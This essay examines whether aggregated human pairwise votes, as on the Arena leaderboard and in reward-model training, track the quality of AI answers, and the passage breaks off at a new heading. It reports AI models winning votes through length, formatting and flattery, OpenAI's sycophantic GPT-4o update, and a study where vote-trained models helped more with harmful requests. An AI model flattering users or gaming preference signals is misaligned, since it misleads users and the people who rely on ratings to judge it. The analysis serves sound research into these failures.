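# Whether aggregate human preference can track quality in AI outputs

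## How votes become scores, and what quality could mean

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text in reply to a request, called a prompt. Many prompts, such as those asking for a cover letter or advice, have no answer key for marking a reply right or wrong. Developers and researchers therefore show people two answers to the same prompt and ask them to pick the better one, a choice known as a pairwise vote. Pooling many people's votes gives a score or ranking for each model, called the aggregate preference. Companies use these rankings to show how their models compare with rivals, and they train new models on similar votes.

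Researchers disagree about what pooled votes measure. Some think the votes track the quality of answers closely enough to be relied on. Critics reply that voters reward whatever looks good at a glance, or that training on votes pushes models towards a bland average. More sceptical researchers argue that answers have no single quality for votes to track. Assessing any of these positions requires understanding how votes become scores and what a "good answer" might mean.

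### From a prompt to a leaderboard

The best-known source of pairwise votes is Arena, a public website that opened in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Its founders chose comparison over marks out of ten because it is hard to hold thousands of strangers to one grading scale, and much easier to ask each of them which of two answers is better (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*).

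Suppose a tenant asks Arena for a letter demanding a deposit back from a landlord. Arena picks two models and shows their letters side by side, without names. The tenant can vote for either letter, call a tie, or reject both as bad, and can ask follow-up questions before deciding. The models' names appear only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the voter did not yet know them. If the tenant keeps chatting after voting, Arena picks two new models for the next reply, according to its *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. Nobody pays the tenant, and LMArena has told visitors that they need not vote when unsure.

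Arena then pools the votes and filters them. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes filtering out conversations in which a model reveals its identity and users with statistically unusual voting patterns. Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from comparisons inserted into a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats. Those votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat, so Arena added a correction for each bias. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before it appears on the leaderboard. New and leading models may appear in comparisons more often than others, so the score calculation reweights the votes to compensate.

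### The scoring formula

Arena converts the pile of wins and losses into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Each competitor gets one number, and the difference between two numbers gives the chance that one beats the other. If d is A's rating minus B's, then on Arena's scale:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If two models are 100 points apart, 10^(−100/400) is about 0.56, so the higher-rated model should win 1/1.56, or about 64%, of decisive votes. A 15-point gap gives 52%. The 400 is a convention from chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French voting site, points out that this number sets the reporting scale but doesn't change the order of the models.

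A computer finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Only differences between ratings enter the formula, so a rating of 1,500 means nothing by itself. The site first used Elo, the chess system, which updates a player's rating after each game and gives recent games more weight because players improve or decline. LMSYS, the research group behind the site, announced the switch from Elo in a 2023 blog post, *Chatbot Arena*. It reasoned that since most released models don't change and it already had the full history of votes, it could fit all the votes at once, regardless of order, and get steadier ratings.

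By 22 November 2026 the text leaderboard published by Arena (2026) rested on 9,241,799 votes and covered 427 models. Some of its gaps, run through the formula, look like this:

| Gap in points | Expected share for the leader | Comparison on the board |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 51% | Gemini 4 Carbon (first, 1,527) and Gemini 4 Argon (second, 1,520) |
| 15 | 52% | Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon (third, 1,512) |
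| 34 | 55% | Gemini 4 Carbon and Muse Spark 1.2 (fifteenth, 1,493) |
| 91 | 63% | Gemini 4 Carbon and DeepSeek-V4-Flash (1,436) |
| 222 | 78% | Gemini 4 Carbon and Granite 4.1 8B, a small model (1,305) |

The top models on the board have similar scores. A voter who compared the first model with the fifteenth 100 times would be expected to prefer the first about 55 times. Gaps this small are hard to confirm. Telling a true 52% from an even contest at the usual 95% standard takes roughly 2,000 decisive votes between the two models, although votes against shared opponents help. A sample calculation in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published ranking code, gives leading models of 2025 margins of error between about 6 and 16 points either way. Such margins would leave much of the current top fifteen in effect tied, though models with many votes have narrower ones. LMArena therefore began to report a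 "rank spread" next to each rank, which shows the best and worst places the margins allow.

Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, so a 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes only if there are no ties. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) examined 1.8 million Arena votes and found that 35% of those between unrelated models were ties. At that rate, a model with a 100-point lead gets about 46 or 47 wins, 35 ties and 18 or 19 losses in every hundred votes. It still scores 64 points out of 100, but it wins 72% of the votes that name a winner.

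Giving each model a single number requires a bolder assumption. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, the formula implies that A beats C 76% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. Bakshi and colleagues tested this and found that it fails systematically for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. This is probably because related models write alike, so voters choose based on the few details that differ. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for this, the order of the leaderboard barely changed. The formula therefore summarizes how voters rank models fairly well, but is less accurate for particular match-ups. It would fit just as well if every voter simply chose the longer answer, a concern that Arena partly addresses with style control, which adjusts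 for length and formatting.

### Votes as a training target

A language model starts as a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Developers usually train it next to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Many then use preference optimisation, meaning any training that makes a model produce answers people prefer.

People cannot read and compare all the answers that this training involves, so developers commonly build a second model, called a reward model, to stand in for them. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Developers show it pairs of answers that people, often paid raters, have already compared, and adjust it until the preferred answer tends to get the higher number. Most reward models also use the Bradley-Terry formula, as Bakshi and colleagues note, but they rate one answer to one prompt, whereas Arena rates a whole model across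 all prompts.

Training then runs in a loop. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely next time. The reward model is reliable only for text resembling what the raters saw, so a language model that changes too much may produce strange text that scores well without being good. Developers therefore add a KL penalty (named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler), which grows as the model's word probabilities move away from where they started. A larger penalty weight, written β, keeps the model closer to its starting point, even when moving further would raise its scores.

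Arena's *How It Works* says the site shares some visitor feedback with developers, so the tenant's vote may also enter this loop. If people asking for letters tend to choose ones with bold headings and a confident tone, a model trained on their choices will write more letters like that. Whether those letters also help more tenants get their deposits back depends on why people chose them.

### Preference and discriminating judgement

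Suppose one of the tenant's two letters is long and firm, with headings, and gives the landlord a legal deadline of 60 days. The other is short, names the sum and gives the correct deadline, which is 30 days where the tenant lives. The tenant does not know the law, reads both for a minute and picks the long one because it sounds as if a lawyer wrote it. A housing adviser would pick the short one, because a landlord who knows the rules could use the wrong date to stall for another month.

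If the long letter instead has the right deadline but asks for half the money, the tenant notices at once and picks the short letter, and so does the adviser. The tenant, as the voter, can see this flaw but lacked the knowledge to spot the wrong deadline.

A vote records what someone chose with the time and knowledge they had. A discriminating judgement is an assessment by someone able and willing to detect the features that make an answer good or bad of its kind. The kind of answer sets the standard, so a letter about a deposit should get the deposit back, while a bedtime story has a different purpose. Willingness matters as much as ability, because a housing adviser who skims two letters at the end of a long day may choose no better than the tenant. The tenant may also know something relevant that the adviser doesn't, such as that a stern letter would sour relations with a landlord whose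 reference she needs.

Chiang and colleagues tried to measure the difference on real votes. They gave graduate students the prompts and answers from a sample of Arena comparisons and asked them to check the facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per comparison. The students disagreed with the original voters somewhat more than with each other, and Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the extra disagreement to voters making mistakes or missing factual errors.

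Many voters pay attention. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller voting site and planted comparisons in which one answer was off-topic. Voters passed 100 of the 102 in the opening round. But 394 of the 1,685 ordinary votes in that round failed the team's checks, which included whether the voter had had time to read both answers. Even attentive voters need some legal knowledge to spot a wrong legal deadline, which they don't need to spot an off-topic answer.

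### Three claims inside "votes track quality"

People who say that votes track quality may mean any of three things, each of which can be true while another is false. The item claim is that a vote usually picks the better of two answers. The ranking claim is that pooled votes put models in the right order. The target claim is that votes are safe to train on, meaning that a model that learns to win more of them gets better.

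The ranking claim can hold even when the item claim is weak. Suppose model A writes the better answer to 70 prompts in every 100, and voters recognise the better answer only 60% of the time, with their mistakes falling at random. A wins 42 of the 70 comparisons it should win and 12 of the 30 it should lose, or 54 in all. With enough votes, A still ranks ahead, but its lead is 28 points instead of the 147 it would have if voters always recognised the better answer. Close scores can therefore mean that the models are similar in quality or that voters have trouble telling which answers are better.

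Random mistakes do less harm to a ranking than mistakes that consistently favour one model. Suppose two models are equally good and voters pick the better answer 90% of the time, which would be excellent, but all their mistakes favour the model that writes longer answers. That model wins 60% of the votes and leads by 70 points, about twice the distance between first and fifteenth place on Arena's November board. The ranking is wrong even though the item claim holds comfortably.

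The target claim requires more of votes, because training changes a model's answers in whatever direction earns more votes, rather than just sampling them. In a small example, Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents train the same base model for six days, then had people compare the results in blind votes. At this stage, people's ratings correlated fairly well (0.73) with progress on standard tests of ability. Each agent then received the votes involving its own model and had three more days to improve it.

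Eight of the ten models did better in votes against a fixed reference model, even after an adjustment for length and formatting. Their test results barely changed, and gains in votes had no clear relation to gains on the tests (the correlation was −0.19). The model that gained most in votes had lengthened its typical answer from 61 to 508 tokens, or word pieces. Another model gave far more help with harmful requests, and its score on a test of such help rose from 2.6 to 24.5. The votes ranked the models in reasonable agreement with the tests but were a poor guide to which changes would improve test results. However, ten models is a small sample, and the agents could do other things in their extra days besides follow the votes. Standard tests also miss much of what people want from an assistant, and the 61-token answers may have been too short.

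Training can also succeed when individual votes are poor, because a reward model learns from many comparisons and random mistakes tend to cancel out, much as they do on a leaderboard. For both rankings and training, the mistakes that voters share matter most.

### Measures of agreement

The simplest way to test the item claim is to measure percentage agreement, which is how often two judges pick the same winner when given the same comparisons. Chiang and colleagues found that Arena voters agreed with the study's fact-checking students 73% to 83% of the time, and that the students agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time.

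Percentages like these can overstate agreement, because two judges who share a favourite will often agree by chance. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the agreement observed, then dividing by the most that the judges could have gained over chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The correction can be large. In one of the match-ups that Chiang and colleagues examined, between GPT-4-Turbo and the much weaker Llama-2-13B, Arena voters chose GPT-4-Turbo 81% of the time and one of the students chose it 89% of the time. Two judges who chose at those rates without reading the answers would agree on about 75% of comparisons. The voters and that student agreed on 73%, which puts kappa at about zero. Kappa between the two students is roughly 0.5. These values are approximate because they treat every label as a choice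 for one model or the other, and allowing for ties would raise them. Even so, 73% agreement in such a lopsided match-up is weak support for the item claim. It is consistent with the ranking claim, because the voters and both students all ranked GPT-4-Turbo first.

The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's tau. It is the number of pairs of models that the rankings place in the same order, minus the number they place in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Ten models make 45 pairs, so two rankings that agree on 40 and disagree on 5 have a tau of 0.78. Tau ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. A high tau is easy to reach when the models range from very weak to very strong, and much harder among fifteen models separated by 34 points.

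The odds ratio shows how strongly a feature of an answer is associated with winning. Odds are wins divided by losses, so a 60% win rate means odds of 1.5 and a 50% rate means odds of 1. If answers with bullet points win 60% of their votes and otherwise similar answers without them win 50%, the odds ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The answers need to be otherwise similar because other differences between them can also affect the votes. In the first round of votes that Huang and colleagues collected, for example, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes, odds of about 2.6 to 1, but some of that may reflect better models writing more. The Bradley-Terry formula is built on odds, so an odds ratio converts directly into rating points, and a ratio of 1.5 corresponds to about 70 points.

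## The case that votes track quality

Arena's founders judge an AI model by how well it satisfies its users. At a machine-learning conference in 2024, LMSYS called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". An end-to-end test checks whether a finished product does its job, instead of testing its parts. The tenant's vote covers the whole letter, whereas a test of legal knowledge covers only part of what a model needs to write it. In the example LMSYS showed at the conference, the voter chose a correct, well-organised answer over one that misinterpreted the question.

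Arena has sold evaluations to AI developers and other companies since September 2025, so it has a commercial interest in people trusting votes. But its reasons for trusting them predate the business, and some are strong.

### What the voter knows

The person who wrote a prompt knows why they asked and who will read the result. An outside grader sees only the prompt and may miss, for example, that a tenant needs a good reference from her landlord. LMArena says its voters judge answers to their own prompts, take part out of interest, and include specialists whom data-labelling firms could not hire. It gave no figure for how many voters are specialists.

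How much the voter's knowledge helps depends on the question. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* includes some real prompts. In one, a user wants Python code that calculates a start date and an end date. The user states which two dates the code should produce for that day, so they can run both programs and see which is right. Another user wants to get rid of algae in an aquarium, and might not find out which advice worked until weeks after voting. A third asks how to enforce an adjudication order in India, probably because they do not know the law.

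An expert could judge the aquarium and legal answers better than the users who asked for them. The argument from users' own knowledge is strongest for things they can see at once, such as whether a program runs or whether the model understood their question.

### Fresh prompts and many subjects

The usual alternative to votes is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers. Once the questions are public, they can end up in training data, and a model can then score well by repeating answers it has seen. LMArena reported in June 2025 that about 70% of each month's prompts were fresh, so a model could not memorise the test. Developers can still learn what voters like, however. LMArena said that companies test models on the site to learn, for example, which phrasing sounds more helpful and what tone feels more human.

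Benchmarks also leave out many requests that have no single right answer. When LMSYS sorted Arena's prompts by topic in 2024, it found 600 clusters, including poetry and medical questions, and the largest held only 1% of the prompts. The mix matters because a model's lead varies by subject. LMSYS took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had an AI judge compare GPT-4's answers with those of Llama 2 70B, an open model. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% of those on film recommendations. A panel of programmers and a panel of film critics would have judged the gap between the two models very differently. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Midha, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025), an interview with Arena's founders, argues that expert-only benchmarks are no longer enough.

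LMArena now sorts prompts into 23 occupational fields and uses an AI model to tag about 5.5% of prompts as expert-level, based on the prompt alone. On these prompts, the scores of the top thirty models span 84 points, compared with 56 in random samples with the same number of votes. Voters with harder questions may therefore notice larger differences between models, although a stronger shared preference for one style would also spread the scores.

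LMArena found that its ranking on expert prompts largely matched the ranking from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that relies on expert graders. Only five models appear in both rankings, and LMArena did not know whether GDPval tested the reasoning or the ordinary version of Claude Opus 4.1. Kendall's tau between the rankings is 0.8 if it was the reasoning version and 0.4 if it was the ordinary one.

Arena's coverage has limits too. In 2024 LMSYS expected most of its voters to be AI hobbyists and researchers, and warned that prompts typed into a chat site might not represent specialised professional work. The site has since grown to more than 10 million monthly visitors, according to Angelopoulos in *$100M in eight months*, so its users are probably more varied now. For long tasks done by AI agents, Arena has also begun to measure whether the agent completed the task and how often it made things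 up, which users may be unable to tell from the result.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Even if many voters judge poorly, pooling their votes may give a reliable result. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the mathematical argument for this in 1785. His theorem covers a choice between two options, one of which is right whatever the voters think. It assumes that every voter has the same chance of picking the right option, that this chance is more than half, and that votes are independent, meaning that one voter's chance of being right is the same whether or not other voters are right. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

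For an odd number of voters, n, the chance of a correct majority is the sum of the chances of every result in which more than half are right:

P(correct majority) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n. The results for voters slightly better and slightly worse than a coin toss are:

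| Independent voters | Correct majority if each is right 55% of the time | Correct majority if each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

In a group of 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, about 56 will typically be right, give or take 5. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer are right. As the group grows, the share of correct votes settles closer to 55%, and a wrong majority becomes very unlikely. If voters are right only 45% of the time, a wrong majority becomes almost certain as the group grows.

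Unlike jurors, Arena's voters each write their own prompt and so see different answers. Together they decide which of two models is better overall, and a vote is right if it goes to the better model. In the earlier example, voters recognised the better answer only 60% of the time, and the better model received 54% of the votes. With that share, it leads about 79% of the time after 101 votes and about 99% of the time after 1,001.

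### Mistakes that voters share

Voting in private does not make votes independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), people who never influence each other can still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same evidence or think in the same ways. If 101 tenants who don't know the legal deadline each read the two deposit letters alone, the long letter's lawyerly tone will mislead most of them, and asking another thousand such tenants would not help.

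Suppose that in 80% of comparisons nothing misleads the voters, and each is right 65% of the time. In the other 20%, the worse answer has some attractive feature, and each voter is right only 15% of the time. On average, voters are still right 55% of the time. But a majority of 101 will be right about 80% of the time, because it will get almost all of the straightforward comparisons right and almost all of the misleading ones wrong. A million voters would do no better, whereas a million independent voters who were each right 55% of the time would almost never be wrong as a group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a very large group is only "as good as the facts" that its members share.

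Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the cost of shared mistakes among nine AI models acting as judges. The models answered questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

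Here, k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' mistakes, which is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if the judges always go wrong together. The nine models had a φ of 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges like them could not raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. On one set of 1,000 questions, the panel's majority was right 72% of the time, barely more than its best member. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges of the same ability would have reached about 94%.

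People shared fewer mistakes. Kohli estimated that ten human answers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the set of questions. However, this method treats the human majority as correct, so it cannot detect a mistake that most people make.

Arena's votes should be more independent than several people's answers to the same question, because its voters judge responses to different prompts. If a model puts the wrong deadline in a tenant's letter, the error misleads only that tenant and not every voter. But voters' shared liking for long answers affects votes on most prompts, and more votes only make the resulting lead for longer-winded models look more certain.

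### The 2024 expert check

In 2024 LMSYS tested its voters against the fact-checking graduate students mentioned earlier. It drew 160 comparisons at random from two match-ups, GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B and GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo, although its description leaves unclear whether 160 was the total or the number for each match-up. The students, whom LMSYS called experts, came from the University of California, Berkeley, and did not know which model had written each answer. LMSYS also had GPT-4 judge the same comparisons. The judges agreed at these rates:

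| Judges compared | GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B | GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| Voters and GPT-4 | 75.6% | 75.6% |

LMSYS concluded that the votes were of decent quality. It thought experts disagreed with each other mostly because some prompts have no single right answer. It reported that voters agreed with experts 5 to 10 percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other, and attributed most of that gap to voters' mistakes, including missed factual errors.

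The gap was larger with Llama-2-13B, where voters agreed with the experts about 14 points less often than the experts agreed with each other. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the average difference was only about 1 point. After a rough correction for chance, voters in that match-up agreed with expert 2 more (a kappa of about 0.4) than the two experts agreed with each other (less than 0.2). This is the check's best evidence for the item claim, because voters predicted expert 2's choices at least as well as expert 1 did. But with 160 comparisons or fewer, each agreement rate has a margin of error of roughly 5 to 10 points.

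A bigger problem is that the models were so unequal. LMSYS reported that in Arena's votes at the time, GPT-4-Turbo won 79% of the time against Llama-2-13B and 77% against GPT-3.5-Turbo. On Arena's scale, those are gaps of about 230 and 210 points, similar to the gap between first place and the small Granite model on the November 2026 board. Someone who always chose GPT-4-Turbo without reading anything would have agreed with the voters in about 81% of the comparisons with Llama-2-13B and 76% of those with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Expert 1, who checked the facts, agreed with the voters less often than that in both match-ups.

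The check therefore supports the ranking claim well only for models that are far apart. It cannot show that votes correctly order the closely matched models at the top of the current board. Better models may also make errors that are harder for voters to notice than Llama-2-13B's.

### Right on average

The case for votes does not require most voters to be good judges. Mathematicians have extended Condorcet's theorem to voters of unequal ability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the majority of a very large group is still almost certain to be right if its members are right more than half the time on average, even if many individual members are not. The votes must still be independent, and adding a voter no longer always helps, because the new voter may be worse than the existing ones.

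Suppose Arena draws its voters at random from a crowd in which 20% know the subject and vote for the better model 80% of the time. Another 70% cannot tell the difference and vote at random. The remaining 10% like something superficial about the worse model's answers and vote for the better model only 20% of the time. On average, the better model gets 53% of the votes. It leads after 101 votes about 73% of the time, after 1,001 votes about 97% of the time, and after 10,000 votes practically always.

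Four-fifths of these voters contribute nothing or do harm, yet the ranking comes out right. An expert who compared individual votes with their own judgments would find very little agreement, so low item-level agreement does not by itself refute this version of the position. It can fail only if shared mistakes outweigh the crowd's knowledge. If the group that likes the superficial feature grows from 10% to 20%, replacing some of the voters who choose at random, its votes exactly cancel those of the voters who know the subject, and no number of votes will reveal the better model. If the group grows to 30%, the worse model leads after 1,001 votes about 97% of the time.

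## The case that votes reward what looks good

Many critics of Arena believe superficial features decide too many of its votes. They say people skim both answers and choose the longer, tidier, more confident or more flattering one.

Their argument depends on some features taking longer to notice than others. A reader sees length, headings and bullet points at a glance, and picks up a confident or flattering tone within a sentence or two. Finding a false statement may mean looking something up, which took LMSYS's fact-checkers several minutes per comparison. The less time voters spend, the more their choices depend on what they can notice quickly, so a model could win more votes without its answers becoming more accurate.

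### Surge AI's 500 votes

Surge AI, a company that sells expert review of AI training data, wrote in a January 2026 essay that Arena's voters spend two seconds skimming and don't check facts. It said the easiest ways to climb the leaderboard are to write longer answers, format them heavily and add emojis. Surge re-read 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

The essay describes two of these votes. In one, the winning answer wrongly placed a line of Dorothy's from *The Wizard of Oz* at her first sight of the Emerald City, and the losing answer correctly placed it at her arrival in Oz. In the other, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The rectangular pan covers 117 square inches and the round one about 64, so a recipe for one pan would make nearly twice or about half as much batter as the other needs.

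Anyone could find these mistakes by watching the film or measuring the pans. The voters probably could have judged these answers but did not make the effort, which is consistent with the charge that they skim. But Surge picked the two examples to make its point, and they do not show how often such votes occur.

The 52% is harder to interpret. The judges were Surge staff, and the company stands to gain if AI developers lose faith in public votes. Careful judges will often choose differently when two answers are about equally good, and Surge's essay doesn't report how often its judges disagreed with each other, so readers can't tell how much of the 52% reflects careless voting.

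Ties could also explain much of the 52% disagreement. Bakshi and colleagues found a tie rate of 35%. If Surge's votes had the same rate, and its readers always named a winner and counted every tie as a disagreement, ties would account for 35 of the 52 points. The readers would then have disagreed with about 26% of the votes that named a winner, which is within the 17% to 27% disagreement that LMSYS found between its voters and fact-checkers. If all 500 votes named a winner, however, the voters did no better than a coin toss by Surge's standard. The essay does not explain how Surge chose the votes or treated ties, so either is possible.

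Some voters take more care than Surge acknowledges. In *LMArena is a cancer on AI*, a Hacker News discussion opened by jumploops, one voter described asking about niche subjects they know well, so that mistakes are easy to spot. Another reader doubted that this voter was typical. Huang and colleagues also found a mix of careful and careless voting when they checked their smaller site.

### Llama 4 Maverick

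Surge's main example of a model built to win votes is Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in early April 2025. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the software developer Simon Willison noted that Maverick had reached second place on Arena, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. He then added a correction saying that the version on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released. In its announcement, Meta had attributed the score of 1,417 to "an experimental chat version".

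In a statement on 8 April, which Willison reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made clear that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, promised to test the released version and changed its policies. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reported that the experimental version consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons. By 12 April the released version ranked 32nd. *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* (Tech Edition) listed GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the models above it, most of them already months old.

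The thirty-place difference suggests that Meta gained many votes by tuning a model to please voters. With controls for length and formatting, the experimental version fell only from second place to fifth. Its friendly tone may explain much of the remaining advantage, or its answers may have been more useful. Ranks can also exaggerate differences between models, and The Decoder warned that many of the score gaps were small.

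The 32nd-place ranking was not obviously a better measure of the released model either. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Maverick 49 points on an index of seven standard tests, almost level with GPT-4o's 50 and ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But Maverick answered only 28% of questions about very long stories correctly, compared with 91% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta said that some early results were poor because other companies were still adjusting their set-ups. The released version's test results are therefore mixed, and they don't show whether the experimental version was any more capable.

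### Private testing on Arena

Meta had tried many versions on Arena before the launch. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and traced unreleased models to their developers. They found 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard, plus 16 more from Meta on the image leaderboard. Developers could see how each variant scored, release one variant and leave the other scores unpublished.

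Choosing the highest of several scores inflates the result even if all the variants are identical. Each score combines the model's true rating with some luck in which voters and prompts it happened to get. The variant with the highest score has usually been lucky. If s₁ to s_N are the scores of N identical variants, then on average the highest score exceeds any one variant's score:

E[max(s₁, …, s_N)] > E[s₁]

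Singh and colleagues put the gain in their simulation at about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena replied that the size of the gain depended entirely on how widely the researchers had chosen to spread the scores. Arena's own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7* explains that the simulated submissions were identical, so this result measures only luck.

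Arena's figure is plausible for identical models. After 3,000 votes, about a third of them ties, luck typically moves a score by about 5 points in either direction. The highest score among 50 identical models will on average be about 11 points above their true rating. A model with an 11-point lead wins only about 52% of votes, but 11 points was more than the gap between first and second place on Arena's November 2026 board. Another 3,000 votes would roughly halve the advantage.

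Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a small model to Arena without telling the site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who can choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

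If voters really do prefer some variants to others, choosing the most popular one does not make its score wrong, because the released model will go on winning more votes. Arena defended private testing on these grounds. According to The Decoder, it said that if testing helps developers optimise for millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". Willison objected that Arena had skipped over the problem of developers picking their best score and hiding the rest, which encourages them to game the system.

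The disagreement depends on what voters respond to. Private testing helps developers find their best model if voters mostly notice better answers, but the model with the most appealing style if they mostly notice emojis and length. The number of variants tested doesn't show which is true.

In another, more informative experiment, Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts with an AI judge. Increasing the share of Arena data from none to 70% raised the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought limited gains on other tasks. The models had apparently learned something specific to Arena, although this could be the kinds of requests its visitors make as well as the style they like. Arena objected that the test involved no human voters.

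Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard and had complained that Arena showed its model too rarely. Arena says any developer may test models privately when there is capacity. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Arena also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model collected 2,000 new votes.

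### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI collects users' preferences through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Researchers call this tendency to please users by agreeing with them sycophancy. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's account of what went wrong.

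OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. For this update it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, such as new uses of ChatGPT's memory of past chats, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how an added signal can do this. Suppose the main signal rates a candid answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal rates the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal 20%, the candid answer wins by 0.16 to 0.10. If the weights shift to 60% and 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.20 to 0.12. Training would then favour flattery, even though neither signal's ratings had changed.

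Before release, the update did well on most of OpenAI's automated tests, none of which specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI then gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. The users seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI chose the positive results from users over these subjective warnings and released the update.

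Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four said that test users had preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. According to OpenAI's account, its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss that problem.

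The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained about unearned praise. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. It began restoring an earlier version on Monday and later called the release "the wrong call".

The test users and the expert testers assessed the same model and reached opposite conclusions, so pooled preference conflicted directly with expert judgement. The expert testers knew OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy. They had also spent a long time with the model and were looking for faults. Most test users probably wanted a good answer to their own question, and a flattering reply could feel like one. Adding more test users would not have revealed the fault if most of them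 liked the flattery.

The complaints after release also came from users, so this was not simply a case of experts being right and users being wrong. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A compliment may be pleasant in one answer but irritating or harmful after twenty. However, the users who complained were the most vocal and may not have represented the rest.

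One correct warning also doesn't establish how reliable the testers were. OpenAI has not published how often updates that felt wrong to its testers proved harmless. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2025) suggested that the new version may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed only in personal reflection and debate. If so, the A/B test could have measured average satisfaction correctly but missed the conversations in which the model did the most harm.

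Lambert also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suggested that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Arena's voters do both. Knowing their own needs may help them judge the answers, but a model can also win their votes by telling them their ideas are good. A tenant who asks whether her landlord has treated her unfairly may prefer the answer that agrees with her, while a stranger comparing the same two answers has less reason to prefer it.

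### How people rate flattery

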